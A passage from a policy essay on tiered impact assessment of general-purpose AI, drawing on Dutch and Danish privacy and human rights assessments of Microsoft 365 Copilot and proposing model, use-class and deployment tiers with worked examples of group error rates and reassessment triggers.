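Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) reports that two medium and nine low risks remained in September 2025. One medium risk concerned inaccurate information about people, and the other concerned the 18-month limit, which the assessors still considered too long. SURF, which had advised against using Copilot, now advised using it with restraint. According to *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed*, a post by Kimmijser, a manager at Microsoft, both medium risks and SURF's advice remained unchanged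 after a further assessment in May 2026.

Even with SURF's assessment, each institution still had to decide which work and learning tasks it would allow, write rules for staff and students, block Copilot's access to the Bing search engine, and monitor the quality of the results. SURF also asked institutions to send it copies of complaints about inaccurate personal data, which gave it evidence for its next assessment. Each was better placed to do its own part, because a single institution would probably have had less influence over Microsoft than SURF did, and SURF couldn't know how every institution would use Copilot.

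These assessments covered privacy but not distribution. A student can lose an opportunity because of false information, but a data protection assessment doesn't have to establish whether Copilot makes more such mistakes about students with foreign names, or whether pupils at richer schools gain more because their schools can pay for licences.

The central government tried to look beyond privacy. SLM Rijk's *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024) describes a broader human rights assessment of Copilot that the office began voluntarily. SLM Rijk stopped before finishing because it found the method less suitable for a general-purpose system. It planned to look for additional methods and official guidance, but it doesn't appear to have published a completed version.

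Utrecht University has now revised the method. In the accompanying guide, *Toelichtingsdocument Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes*, Gerards, Muis and colleagues (2026) advise organisations to define concrete uses of a general-purpose system, each with its own goal, before they start. They also advise considering what else staff might use it for and how to prevent that. A school could then assess drafting pupils' reports separately from summarising meetings. This makes the questions answerable, but it leaves the combined effects of all the uses unassessed.

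### A scheme with three tiers

The Dutch case suggests adding a tier of assessment between the model and the individual deployment. The table sketches such a scheme for the invented screening and tutoring model. The scheme is a proposal, though existing law already requires parts of the model and deployment tiers.

| | Model | Class of use | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The model in general | All ranking of job applicants with it | One city council's vacancies |
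| Who does it | The developer, with outside evaluators | A public body, with product builders and people who represent applicants | The council |
| What they decide | Whether and how to release the model, and which uses to forbid | The conditions for this use, such as a human check | Whether to use the model here, and with what safeguards |
| What they pass on | Results by group, test conditions, important gaps, and customers by sector | A standard test, an agreed measure of harm, and questions for each deployer | People affected and errors by group, and complaints |
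| What triggers a fresh assessment | A new version or capability | A shift in the use mix, or the same error at many deployers | A new task, a different group of applicants, or a change of model |

Developers, deployers and public bodies have to share information with each other. Suppose the developer finds the gap in error rates between groups X and Y. It gives the public body the results and explains that all the CVs were in English. The public body then designs a test in Polish, consults applicants on how much harm a wrongful rejection does, and requires employers to recheck a sample of rejections. The council counts its applicants and reports what its recheck finds.

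The public body can then detect a difference in error rates that no single employer could. Telling a 10% rate from a 15% rate takes about 690 applicants from each group, and 35 employers with 20 applicants from each group have a total of 700 per group. If a second recruiter at every employer rereads all 40 applications, the public body can expect to find about 70 wrongful rejections in X and 105 in Y. The employers need a common definition of a wrongful rejection, and differences between employers would add some uncertainty.

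Adding up the effects across uses requires one more step. The first section's formula now has to cover every deployer, *d*, as well as every use:

E(g) = Σ n(g,u,d) × v(g,u,d), summed over all uses u and all deployers d.

In the screening and tutoring example, the public body responsible for recruitment might find a loss of 750 units for Y, while the one responsible for education finds a gain of 200. Somebody has to add the two results to find the net loss of 550. A statistics office could do this if the public bodies had agreed on the groups and the unit of welfare. It should also publish the separate results.

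### When to assess again

A trigger is useful only if somebody can measure it. Take the same example, in which screening costs group Y an average of 0.75 units per applicant (15% × 5) and tutoring gains it 1 unit per pupil. If the model reaches 1,200 people in Y, and *s* of them are applicants, Y's total is

E(Y) = (1,200 − s) − 0.75 × s = 1,200 − 1.75 × s.

Y produces a net loss once *s* passes 686, or 57% of the people reached, well before it falls behind X. The public body might therefore order a new assessment when screening reaches 50%, while Y still gains 150 units and there is time to act. Both percentages are shares of people, not conversations.

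A new capability can be a reason to reassess even if no test result changes. Suppose a new version can operate the recruiter's computer and send rejection letters. It still wrongly rejects 15% of Y's applicants, but the recruiter who used to catch some of the mistakes may no longer see the applications. The conditions for that use have to change, though the developer's CV test does not detect the problem.

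A supplier can also replace the model inside a product. According to Topedia's *Reminder* (2026), Microsoft began enabling Anthropic's models in Copilot for certain commercial customers on 7 January 2026. Microsoft later announced in *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default* that these models would be on by default from 4 May unless administrators changed the setting. A customer could then get a different model without doing anything. The supplier should have to notify deployers of such a change and rerun the standard test before making it.

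### Deferral, cost, open models and speed

Critics of the scheme could say that three tiers let each party rely on the other two. The developer leaves the assessment of hiring to the employer, the employer trusts the public body, and the public body assumes that the developer has tested the model. Something similar has happened in the Netherlands. In the Algoritmeregister, the government's public list of algorithms, one organisation using Copilot gives the same link for its data protection assessment and its human rights assessment. The link appears to lead to SLM Rijk's memo, which reports that the human rights assessment was never finished.

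Another organisation in the Algoritmeregister had its compliance officers check whether each risk in the central assessment applied to its own experiment. To make such checks standard, a rule could require every assessor to hand over a list of open questions and name who should answer each one. The deployer couldn't start until somebody had answered the questions about severe harms. This would slow some harmless uses, so the public body would have to keep its list short. The public body could also become the weak point if a government underfunded it or appointed people who didn't want to find problems.

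Small deployers would struggle to do a full assessment. Økonomistyrelsen og Statens It's *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026), the Danish government's data protection assessment of Copilot, runs to 245 pages, which is more than a village council could produce. A council can use a shared assessment instead, as Dutch municipalities could. The Informatiebeveiligingsdienst condensed the Dutch findings into a short note and adapted them to municipal work. For example, it pointed out that using Copilot to draft an announcement of a local event poses little or no risk if no personal data is used.

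Microsoft's *Build your own M365 Copilot DPIA* (2025) gives public bodies a template for their own assessments. The template saves work, but a supplier has an interest in which questions its customers ask, and the customers remain legally responsible for the answers. Raman and colleagues want duties to depend on a company's resources and on how severe, widespread, avoidable and unevenly distributed the harm could be. Size alone would be a poor basis for exemptions, since a small landlord can refuse somebody a home. A small deployer could at least count the people affected and send a sample of its decisions to a public body.

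Developers of open models can't do their whole share of the assessment, because they don't see who uses their models. They can still test a model before release, and outsiders can test it afterwards. Organisations that host open models for others, which Raman and colleagues count as providers, can supply some of the missing information. According to Privacy Company's *New DPIA on EduGenAI*, for example, SURF runs open models in its own data centre for Dutch education, so it can set conditions and report on use even though the models' developers can't. An employer that runs an open model on its own computer would still have to assess its deployment. If it doesn't, probably nobody will notice, and there is no good solution to this in the scheme. The developer's decision to release the weights is also hard to reverse, so it deserves the most careful assessment.

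Finally, models change faster than people can assess them. SURF took nine months to update its first assessment of Copilot, and Microsoft introduced Anthropic's models before SURF had finished the next assessment. The Danish agencies issued a second version of their assessment after 12 weeks. American agencies can rely on a programmatic study for five years, but a developer may release several models in a single year.

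However, the whole assessment doesn't have to be repeated for each new version. A developer can run the same few thousand test CVs through every version before releasing it. The public body need only look again if the gap between groups has grown or the model can do something new, because the harm of losing a job offer doesn't change with the version. Measuring what happens to people takes longer. A council with 50 vacancies a year may still be rechecking its rejections when the developer withdraws the model used to make them. Its findings would come too late to correct that model, but they could still help the rejected applicants and provide a baseline for the next version.
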